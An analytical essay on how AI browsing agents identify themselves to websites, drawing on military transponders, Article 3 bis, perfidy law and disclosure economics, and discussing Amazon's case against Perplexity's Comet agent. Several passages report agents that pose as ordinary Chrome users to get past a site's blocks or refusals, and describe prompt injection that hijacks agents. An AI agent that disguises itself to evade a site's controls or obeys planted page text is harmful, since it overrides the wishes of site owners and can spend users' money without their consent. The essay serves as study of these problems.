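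In August 2005, two Greek F-16s caught up with a Helios Airways Boeing 737 that wasn't answering its radio. The fighter pilots saw an empty captain's seat and a first officer slumped over the controls. The cabin had lost air pressure and nearly everyone on board had passed out. The airliner later ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard. The fighter pilots could see that the crew was incapacitated, but from the ground the airliner's silence could have looked like a hijacking.

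Challenging an aircraft can itself be dangerous. According to the Department of Defense investigation, an American warship challenged a British Airways flight near Dubai in June 1988. The pilots answered and turned as instructed, which nearly caused a collision with another airliner. A commander who counts only the aircraft that ignore a challenge misses this kind of harm.

International law also limits what a state may do to a silent aircraft. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. In response, ICAO's members added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. They adopted it in May 1984, and it came into force in October 1998. Article 3 bis has three main parts:

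- States must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and an interception must not endanger the people on board.
- A state may order a civil aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that it is being used for purposes inconsistent with the Convention.
- Civil aircraft must obey such orders, and the countries where they are registered must make that a legal duty.

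An aircraft is protected because it is civil, whether or not it sends a signal. A crew that turns off its transponder may break other rules and face punishment, but the passengers keep their protection. The article also preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, so it doesn't settle every case in which a commander believes an attack has begun. It also doesn't help a military crew work out whether an unknown aircraft is civil, and the captain of the *Vincennes* believed he was firing at a fighter.

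Widespread civil transponders have also made silence more informative. Newer ones use Mode S, which gives each aircraft its own address, and many broadcast their position without being queried. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1993 that if every civil aircraft identified itself, observers would assume that any silent aircraft was military. The armed forces also objected that fixed addresses would let outsiders track individual planes between bases for years. One proposed remedy was to give the military a block of addresses to shuffle among its aircraft, so that an observer would know a plane was American and military, but not which one.

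### How far the comparison applies to agents

There are few aircraft, and governments know most of them. About 25,000 Mark XII sets were in use in 1993, and a military authority issued their keys. Even so, some Army units found handling the keys so burdensome that they trained less with the equipment. A correct Mode 5 reply shows that an aircraft belongs to a known alliance. No central authority issues Web Bot Auth keys, though, so a valid signature may come from a stranger.

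The mix of parties that don't identify themselves is also different. An air force can try to fit every friendly aircraft with a transponder, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that such a system becomes useful only once nearly all of them have one. Ordinary browsers don't sign requests, so an unsigned request to a shop is more like a car without a transponder than a silent aircraft in a war zone.

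Crews also have much less time than a shop does, and they can't undo a mistaken shot. The captain of the *Vincennes* learned of the approaching aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute once it came close. A shop can usually ask for more proof, or allow a few page views while it watches the visitor. If it wrongly turns an agent away, it can apologise and let the agent back in. A shop's mistake usually does less harm too, though an agent that handles medicines or emergency calls could cause much more.

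The difference between defending a carrier and defending a large area applies better to AI agents, because it depends on how much harm each mistake does rather than on the speed of the aircraft. A shop's product pages are like the large area, because the shop can still catch a fraudster at the checkout. A request to redirect a paid order is more like an approach to the carrier, because there may be no later check.

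## Spoofed, borrowed and imitated signals

Admiral Crowe gave the airliner's civil code little weight because an attacker could have sent the same one. The shoe shop has the same problem with any name a stranger can copy. A hostile visitor can also pass as harmless in other ways, and a defence against copied names may do nothing to stop those.

A dishonest party can forge a signal, for example by making a request in the name of an operator that did not send it. It can also capture a genuine signal and replay it, or apply for, buy or steal a genuine credential and misuse it. A visitor can also offer no identity and look like an ordinary member of the public.

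| What the visitor does | Example at the shoe shop | Does cryptography prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forges a signal | Names a well-known operator beside a made-up signature | Yes, if the shop insists on a valid signature and the key is secret |
| Replays a real signal | Resends headers copied from a log | Partly, through expiry times and one-off numbers |
| Obtains a genuine credential for bad ends | Registers a domain, publishes a key and signs every request correctly | No, because the signature really is valid |
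| Looks like the public | Browses as a customer using Chrome | No, because there is no signature to check |

Even forgery stops only where the shop can expect a signature, which it can't yet do with Google-Agent.

### How often each happens on the web

Incapsula, a security company that is now part of Imperva, reported in 2014 that about 4% of visits using Googlebot's name came from impostors, about a third of which were plainly malicious. In 2025, HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of traffic using the names of 16 AI crawlers and agents was fake. On these figures, a crawler's name is usually true, but individual sites can differ greatly from the average. For example, the largest "AI crawler" on Manic's site was a credential scanner.

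The best-documented replays on the web involve login tokens. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a token to send with later requests in place of the password. Anyone who copies the token can use the account. Microsoft detected 147,000 such attacks in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before.

Dishonest parties can easily get genuine credentials, as they have with encryption certificates. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar. In 2017 Vincent Lynch, who worked for a company that sells certificates, counted 15,270 certificates from Let's Encrypt with "PayPal" in the domain name. From a sample, he estimated that 96.7% of them belonged to phishing sites. Let's Encrypt had made no technical mistake, since the applicants did control those domains. A Web Bot Auth key also mainly proves that its owner controls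 a domain, so fraudsters will probably get those keys just as easily.

Automated visitors that look like ordinary users are the hardest to count, but some are detected. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused the AI search company Perplexity of returning to sites as an ordinary browser after they had refused its declared crawler. Cloudflare's detector still recognised these visits as automated, and they failed its challenges. In the same test, Cloudflare found that ChatGPT stopped when a site refused it. Perplexity disputed the report.

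Those visits came from a crawler with no customer account. An agent that runs in a customer's own browser and uses their login is much harder to distinguish from the customer. The main legal fight over undeclared agents is about an agent of this kind.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a product and buy it. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon receives requests from the customer's own computer, not from Perplexity's servers. The requests come through the customer's account, from a browser that identifies itself as Chrome.

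According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity placed orders for customers in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms. In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused.

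Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September. Amazon's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply, and Amazon sued that week.

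Amazon argues first that it did not consent to Comet's agent. Its conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and it had told Perplexity directly that the agent was not welcome. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It also compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

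Amazon also claims three kinds of harm. The agent may miss the best price or delivery option, and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Attackers can hijack it with prompt injection, meaning text planted on a page that the agent treats as instructions. And Amazon had to spend money on finding the agent because Perplexity hid it.

Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that a user's agent works for the user, "not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon", and that companies have no right to discriminate against people for their choice of AI. It added that Comet keeps login details on the customer's device. Perplexity believed Amazon's real concern was that an agent ignores advertisements and sponsored results.

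Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, mostly sides with the customer. Comet sends Chrome's name, but Vivaldi and Brave often do too, because many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. If a store's terms can dictate which software its customers use, another site could ban ad blockers and sue the companies that build them into browsers. The article treats prompt injection as a more serious concern. A malicious seller could hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon's own pages, and nobody has a complete defence. But the article questions whether this is worse than the security flaws found in every browser.

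Perplexity's case differs from those of Vivaldi and Brave, which send Chrome's name so that pages will work. Perplexity kept using the name after Amazon had asked which visits came from an agent, and its agent, unlike an ad blocker, can spend a customer's money. Still, Perplexity had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because a declaration would have gained it nothing at Amazon and probably lost it access to the store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon had explained that a declaration would let it block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that, in the same month as the barrier, Amazon told declared bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away. It used its robots.txt file, which lists what a site asks bots not to visit and which a bot can ignore.

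### The rulings

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent off Amazon during the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

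On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, based on its reading of the word "access". The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Supreme Court has read "access" to mean entering a system or part of one. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so it is the customer who enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which by themselves don't count as entering. California's law defines access more broadly but also applies to the person behind it, so that claim failed too.

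Amazon had relied on an earlier case, in which Power Ventures was liable for continuing to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. The judges said that most of that decision concerned authorisation, whereas Amazon's case failed at the earlier step of access. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Ordinary customers might have committed a crime by using the Assistant under Amazon's reading.

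At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer can't be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops as soon as the connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer, so that the agent would work without the connection. But it also points out that a browser's maker could send commands through a customer's computer without any request from the customer. So knowing that a request came from the customer's machine isn't enough to tell who directed it. The ruling fits the ordinary case, in which the customer asks for a twelve-pack and the agent buys one, but it would fit less well if Perplexity's servers did things no customer had asked for.

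The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They thought customers who chose the Assistant would blame it, not Amazon, for a bad shopping experience.

The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, so the decision doesn't establish that agents may hide what they are. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind the customer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself isn't liable. A duty to declare an agent could fall on shoppers who have never read the terms and don't know what name their browser sends.

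Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, so the August decision is the latest ruling. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

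The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. About three weeks later, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests. The timing may be a coincidence, and a signature also makes Muse easier to block.

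### Ships and aircraft that report false positions

Shipping and aviation have long relied on open signals that anyone can imitate. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and most airliners do so through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). Neither system authenticates its messages. The designers wanted every nearby vessel or aircraft to be able to read the messages, mainly to prevent collisions.

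False positions arise in several ways. A crew can falsify the identity or position its ship broadcasts, for example to hide a visit to a port under sanctions. Someone else can invent a track for a ship that is elsewhere. In June 2021, for example, AIS data showed the British destroyer *Defender* and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a live webcam showed both in port at Odesa. A false satellite-navigation signal can also give a ship's receiver the wrong position, which the ship then broadcasts without the crew intending to deceive anyone.

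Interference with navigation signals has become the largest source of error in some regions. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. The tanker *Front Eagle* appeared to be on dry land in Iran two days before it collided with another tanker. In aviation, OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and planners, estimated that false navigation signals affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August.

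Other ships broadcast nothing. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) identified more than 55,000 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which fishing vessels seemed to have switched AIS off deliberately, hiding up to 6% of the fleet's activity. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images with AIS records and found that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. The figures differ partly because Welch and colleagues could only study vessels that had been broadcasting, while many boats carry no AIS or sail where receivers miss them.

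Authorities check the broadcasts against evidence that the sender doesn't control. The European Maritime Safety Agency combines AIS with satellite radar, which detects a ship's metal hull at night and through cloud. The comparison reveals dark ships, which appear on radar without a matching broadcast, as well as false tracks broadcast from places where radar finds no hull. Investigators can also compare a ship's claimed route with port records and photographs.

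Ground stations can check an aircraft's reported position by timing its signal. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the reported position is 30 kilometres nearer to one station than to another, the message should arrive there 100 microseconds earlier. A different gap means the message came from somewhere else. With enough stations, controllers can calculate where the transmitter is. They can also check the reported position against radar.

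Adding signatures to AIS would solve only part of this problem. A stranger could no longer broadcast as *Defender*, but the *Front Eagle* would have put a valid signature on a false position. Similarly, if an attacker hijacks an honest operator's shopping agent through a planted instruction, the shop receives a correctly signed order that no customer wanted.

### What the law of war forbids

The law of war restricts some kinds of imitation, because a fighter who passes as a civilian can get close enough to kill. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. It defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to trust that the law protects him or requires him to protect someone, with the intent to betray that trust. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

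The ban covers only some kinds of deception. Article 37 expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, because they don't exploit an enemy's respect for the law. A soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire does exploit that respect. This is perfidy, and it makes surrender more dangerous for the next soldier.

This suggests a useful distinction for the web, though no court applies Article 37 there. A fraudster who poses as a customer, receives the shoes and then claims they never arrived exploits the trust that shops extend to customers. An undeclared agent that buys the shoes its user wanted and pays for them also passes as an ordinary customer, but it doesn't use that trust to cheat the shop. The shop may still have good reasons to want to know that the buyer is an agent, such as the risk of hijacking. Those reasons support a duty to disclose the agent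 more than they support treating it as an attacker.

### Protective emblems and a digital version

Medical units can mark themselves with a red cross, red crescent or red crystal to show that they are protected, but the protection doesn't depend on the emblem. An attacker who knows that an unmarked building is a hospital must still spare it. Commanders may even order medical units to cover their emblems to avoid revealing nearby troops. A hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy.

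An emblem painted on a hospital's roof isn't visible to someone who breaks into its computer server. The intruder may see only an address and some files, with nothing to show that they belong to a hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has therefore been developing a digital emblem since 2020, and the IETF has a working group on the subject.

One detailed design is *ADEM* (Linker and Basin, 2023), short for "an authentic digital emblem". It works roughly like this:

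1. A hospital creates a key pair and signs a short statement that lists its protected servers and how long the statement is valid.
2. An authority, such as a government or the ICRC, signs an endorsement of the hospital's public key.
3. The hospital publishes both, for example in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.
4. A military unit that is planning a cyber operation looks up its target. It checks that the hospital's signature is valid, that the statement covers this server, and that the endorsement comes from an authority it recognises.

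The endorsement gives outside confirmation of who holds the key, which Web Bot Auth lacks. It also leaves a record of who vouched for the server, which matters if an army puts a hospital's emblem on a command system.

Linker and Basin add the unusual requirement that the verifier be able to check without revealing itself. A military unit won't look for an emblem if looking warns the target of an attack. Using DNS lookups helps conceal the check because computers make them all the time for ordinary reasons.

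The main objection to the emblem is that criminals who extort money from hospitals could search for it and get a list of organisations that can't tolerate being offline. The usual reply, that they can already find hospitals by name, is convincing for a hospital's public website but less so for a backup server that the hospital rents from a cloud company under a meaningless address. The emblem would reveal most about servers like this, which are also the ones a law-abiding attacker is most likely to hit by mistake. Whether a hospital gains by marking them depends on who is likely to attack it, so it makes sense for the emblem to be voluntary and easy to remove.

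### How imitation wears a signal down

Each successful imitation makes a signal less credible for everyone who uses it honestly. Suppose the shoe shop lets agents load pages quickly if they declare themselves shopping assistants, and 950 honest agents and 50 impostors do so. Impostors are then 5% of declared assistants. If their number grows to 200, their share rises to 17%, and the shop slows down all declared assistants, including the honest ones.

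Some honest operators now find that their agents do better as anonymous Chrome users. If 400 of these agents stop declaring themselves, the shop is left with 550 honest declared assistants and 200 impostors. The impostors' share rises to 27% even though their number hasn't changed. This gives the shop a reason to tighten its limits again, and the remaining operators another reason to stop declaring their agents.

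The padlock icon in web browsers once suggested that a site was trustworthy, but phishing sites could get the certificates needed to display it as easily as banks could. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral icon in 2023, noting that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections. The encryption still worked, and sites had other reasons to keep it, but the padlock had become a misleading sign of honesty.

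A receiver can also start the decline without any impostors. Amazon turned away bots that gave their names, which showed other operators that their bots were likely to be turned away too if they declared themselves. A shop that wants agents to declare themselves has to treat at least some declared agents better than those it catches hiding.

The decline is fastest when a receiver judges all senders of a signal together. Signatures let the shop keep a separate record for each operator, so 200 impostors with their own keys don't damage the standing of an operator with two years of good orders. This protects established operators more than new ones, because an honest newcomer has no record on its first day, and the shop can't tell it from a fraudster who registered a domain that morning.

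Separate records can't restore trust in a signal that everyone has to share. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers freed 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas, and one soldier wore the Red Cross emblem. President Álvaro Uribe admitted this and apologised to the ICRC. No shots were fired, but the operation gave guerrillas a reason to suspect genuine Red Cross teams, which wear the same emblem and had no part in the deception.

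## What silence is evidence of

Impostors make a signature less informative, and they also change what a shop can infer from a missing one. In section 6.11 of the current Web Bot Auth draft, Meunier and Major write that a verifier who receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", including whether it is automated or human and whether it is evading anything.

They offer two reasons. The first is that most web requests have no signature, which is true now but could change. The second is a general principle that the absence of a signal is not evidence about the party that didn't send it. This principle is too strong. If all of a company's couriers wear uniforms, a person at the door without one probably isn't one of them, but if few of them do, the missing uniform means very little.

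### Testing the claim with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the exact condition under which silence means nothing. It says how to update the odds that a sender is hostile after an observation:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the sender is hostile than if it is honest. For a missing signature, it is the share of hostile senders who don't sign divided by the share of honest senders who don't. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, so section 6.11 is right. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines neutral news the same way, as a signal that is equally probable whatever the truth is.

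Suppose 100,000 senders visit the shoe shop, 5,000 of them are hostile, and 99% of the hostile ones don't sign. The table shows what the shop should conclude about an unsigned sender, depending on how many honest senders also don't sign.

| Honest senders who don't sign | Unsigned and honest | Unsigned and hostile | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unsigned sender is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
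| 95% | 90,250 | 4,950 | 1.04 | 5% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,950 | 19.8 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 475 | 4,950 | 198 | 91% |

Hostile senders behave the same way in every row, so only the honest senders' behavior changes the result. When 95% of honest senders don't sign, a missing signature raises the chance of hostility from 5% to 5.2%, so section 6.11 is nearly right in that case, but it is badly wrong when nearly all honest senders sign.

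A signature can be informative even when its absence isn't. In the first row, 4,750 honest senders and 50 hostile ones sign, so a signed sender has about a 1% chance of being hostile.

These figures depend on hostile senders rarely getting valid signatures. Suppose instead that 60% of them do, while 5% of honest senders remain unsigned. The unsigned group then contains 2,000 hostile senders and 4,750 honest ones, so the chance that an unsigned sender is hostile falls from 51% to about 30%. The other 3,000 are in the signed group, where the hostile share rises from less than 0.1% to about 3%.

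Silence could become weak evidence of honesty. If 60% of hostile senders signed but only 5% of honest senders did, about 2% of unsigned senders would be hostile, compared with 39% of signed ones. This could happen soon after a standard is introduced, because a fraudster has more to gain from looking verified than an ordinary customer does.

Whether silence helps tell people from machines also depends on how many automated requests are signed. People don't sign their requests, so a missing signature always makes a human sender at least a little more likely. Suppose 35% of requests are automated. If a tenth of those are signed, 33% of unsigned requests are automated, which is barely lower. If nine tenths are signed, only 5% of unsigned requests are automated, and silence is good evidence of a person.

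The same test applies to a failed attempt to fetch an operator's keys, which Meunier and Major also don't count as evidence. If the fetch failed for 0.1% of honest signed requests and 5% of hostile ones, a failure would multiply the odds of hostility by 50. Meunier and Major are right that a failure doesn't prove malice, but it can still be useful evidence of it.

### Which row a shop is in

As long as people browse without signing, the first row of the table will apply to a shop that considers all its visitors together. The other rows can apply only to a group in which honest senders usually sign, and known agents might become such a group.

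A shop can estimate the ratio from its own records. Suppose 940 of 1,000 orders that went well and 48 of 50 confirmed frauds came without a signature. The ratio is then 0.96 / 0.94, or about 1.02, and the shop should ignore missing signatures when judging who is hostile. The estimate leaves out frauds that nobody noticed, and it will go out of date as more operators start to sign.

### Why silence might come to signify the worst

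Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, that honest senders won't stay silent for long. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside. The seller knows the number and can print it on the box, print a minimum such as "at least three", or print nothing. The seller isn't allowed to lie.

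Suppose buyers assume at first that an unlabelled box holds an average number, 50. Every seller with more than 50 apples then prints a label to get a better price. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 also start printing labels. The average falls to about 12, then 6, and so on, until only empty boxes have no label. Grossman's buyers conclude in one step that an unlabelled box is empty, because they reason that a seller with even three apples would have said so.

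Milgrom proves a general version in which a salesman holds several facts about a product and can conceal any of them. The proof has three steps:

1. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full truth would.
2. A rational buyer isn't fooled on average, so over all possible products, the buyer's opinion must average out to the truth.
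3. If no product gets a lower opinion than it deserves and the average is right, none can get a higher one either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealment.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that any missing fact is very unfavourable.

The same process could in theory happen with agents. Operators with the best records would sign first, which would make the remaining unsigned agents look worse on average. Operators with fairly good records would then sign to avoid being taken for bad ones, and eventually only hostile senders would be silent. But the argument relies on several premises, and each is doubtful for agents:

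| Premise | In the apple market | On the web |
|---|---|---|
| Bad senders can't send the good signal | A seller with an empty box can't truthfully print "at least three" | A fraudster can get a valid signature |
| The signal costs nothing to send or check | Labels are free | Operators must look after keys and sign each request |
| The receiver knows that every sender could send it | Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples | Browsers and many older agents can't sign |
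| Every sender wants the receiver to know the truth about a good product | More apples mean a higher price | A site may block an honest agent because it is an agent |
| Receivers draw the right conclusion from silence | Buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty | A site owner may never have thought about missing signatures |

Grossman's argument covers statements that a buyer can check, such as the weight of a diamond. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can easily test that. A signature is a checkable statement, but only about a key, so a fraudster can make it without lying.

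### When signalling is costly

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. In his model, a manager knows something about a firm's value and decides whether to publish it. According to Zhu's lecture slides on the paper, the manager publishes news above a threshold of quality and withholds the rest. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) notes that the threshold rises with the cost.

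For example, suppose buyers in the apple market pay 10 cents for each apple they expect in a box, and a label costs €1. The threshold for labelling is then 20 apples. A seller with 20 apples gets €2 for a labelled box and keeps €1 after paying for the label. Unlabelled boxes hold between 0 and 20 apples, or 10 on average, so they also sell for €1. If the label costs €2, the threshold rises to 40 and buyers expect 20 apples in an unlabelled box. At €5 or more, labels aren't worth buying even for full boxes.

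When labeling an agent takes money or effort, silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer implies the worst, and it becomes weaker evidence as the burden grows. An operator's benefit from signing depends on how much business the agent does as well as on how good its record is. Someone whose agent buys two pairs of shoes a year gains little from having it recognized and may not bother with keys, however honest they are.

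Richarson also cites Verrecchia's later finding, from 1990, that the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. By the same logic, operators would have more reason to sign if shops linked each signature to a detailed record of past orders than if shops only recorded that a signature was present.

### When some senders cannot signal

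Unravelling also stops if the receiver can't tell whether a silent party had anything to disclose. Milgrom assumed the buyer could detect concealment and suggested dropping this assumption as a promising extension. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

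A seller without a label printer is in a similar position to the uninformed manager. Suppose labels are free again, but one seller in ten has no printer, regardless of how many apples they have. Sellers with printers now label only boxes with more than about 24 apples, which is also the average for unlabelled boxes. If half of the sellers have no printer, both figures rise to about 41, close to the average of 50 for all boxes. Sellers who choose not to label their boxes benefit because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have no printer.

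This model fits the web well today. Most people use browsers that can't sign requests, so a scraper whose operator chooses not to sign looks like an ordinary user. Similarly, an enemy aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query can look like a friendly one with a broken transponder.

The same change can have opposite effects depending on which premise has failed. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager whose investors have information of their own. As the shares become easier to trade, disclosure becomes more likely if it is costly and everyone knows the manager is informed, but it can become less likely if investors aren't sure the manager is informed. For agents, free signing tools would help if honest operators are silent because of the cost, but they wouldn't help a customer whose browser has no way to sign.

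### When receivers are naive

Even if signals are free and everyone can send them, receivers may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment using a simple game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, to compare their beliefs with their actions.

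Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, so senders had good reason to stay silent about bad news.

In the apple market, a few naive buyers are enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose a quarter of buyers assume that every unlabelled box holds 50 apples, and sellers can't tell which ones they are. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then do better without a label, even though labels are free. Naive buyers of these unlabelled boxes pay for 50 apples and get about 10 on average.

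A shop also gets late or incomplete feedback. It finds out about a fraudulent order when the payment fails or the customer disputes it, perhaps weeks later, but it may never find out that a competitor's scraper copied its prices. Its staff could therefore learn to judge unsigned orders fairly well and still misjudge unsigned page views. But most unsigned visitors to a shop are honest, so trusting them is often correct, and the experiment doesn't show that site owners are too trusting.

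### Honest reasons for an agent's silence

An agent's operator can have good reasons not to sign, and some will remain even if Web Bot Auth becomes common:

- The software may be old. Many agents predate the standard, and Meunier and Major expect sites to go on using older methods, such as network addresses, alongside it. A relay can also remove the signature on the way. The draft advises against this, but the shop would see an unsigned request and the operator might not know.
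- Signing costs something. The operator has to protect its keys and keep a directory online, and each signature takes computing time. Browsers and servers normally save space by not resending headers that stay the same, but a fresh signature changes with every request. In the draft's test examples, the signature alone is 88 characters long with one algorithm and 344 with another. This is trivial for Google but may put off a volunteer who maintains a free tool.
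- The user may want privacy. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity, and they say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol. Someone who asks an agent to read about an illness might not want the site to learn even which company's assistant they use.
- The operator may fear a block. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, sent seven AI agents to a test site that used Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. Six of the agents finished their tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot. The researchers think the block probably worked because Manus identified itself.
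- An auditor may need to see what the public sees. The draft lists "providing different content to bots" among the uses of a signature. A shop that recognises a consumer agency's agent could show it lower prices than it shows customers. The agency can check the real prices only if its agent looks like an ordinary visitor, as a restaurant critic books under another name.

The test with Cloudflare's tools was small, and a site owner who switches on a block presumably wants it to work. But the test shows, as Amazon's refusal of declared bots does, that an operator can lose access by declaring its agent. This breaks the unravelling argument in a way that better software can't fix. Milgrom's salesman earns more when the buyer thinks better of the product, so he always wants to reveal good news. A signature reveals both the operator's good record and the fact that the visitor is an agent, so even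 the best-behaved operator does better not to sign at a site that doesn't want agents.

As software is updated and tools get cheaper, fewer agents will probably go unsigned because of old software or cost. Privacy, fear of blocks and audits are likely to keep some honest agents unsigned for good. If these reasons apply to 3% of honest senders in the example above, and hostile senders still rarely sign, the chance that an unsigned sender is hostile can't rise above about 63%. For now, the share of honest senders that don't sign is much larger than 3%. Wang and colleagues name four agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern), all of them ordinary products with many legitimate users.

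### What behaviour and fingerprints add

A shop can use a visitor's browser and behaviour as evidence, in addition to signatures. To measure how much evidence these provide, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Each visitor got a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew for certain who had produced each record.

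Seven agents each completed 1,000 runs. They were the five already named in this section, plus ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome. For comparison, 56 students produced 546 runs on their own computers. A script recorded two kinds of data:

- The browser fingerprint, which consists of technical details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. The researchers turned these into 418 features.
- Behaviour, meaning how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. This gave another 50 features.

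The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. It had to identify each visitor as a person or as a particular one of the seven agents. They report F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Data used | F1 score on familiar tasks | F1 score on a task left out of training |
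|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested, since it doesn't depend on the task |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Quite simple behaviours distinguished the agents from people. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to each button instead of moving across the page as people's did. Some agents pasted text or filled fields without any keystrokes. Those that did type were far faster and more regular than a person, averaging less than 10 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut. With both kinds of data, the classifier came close to its best accuracy after about a minute.

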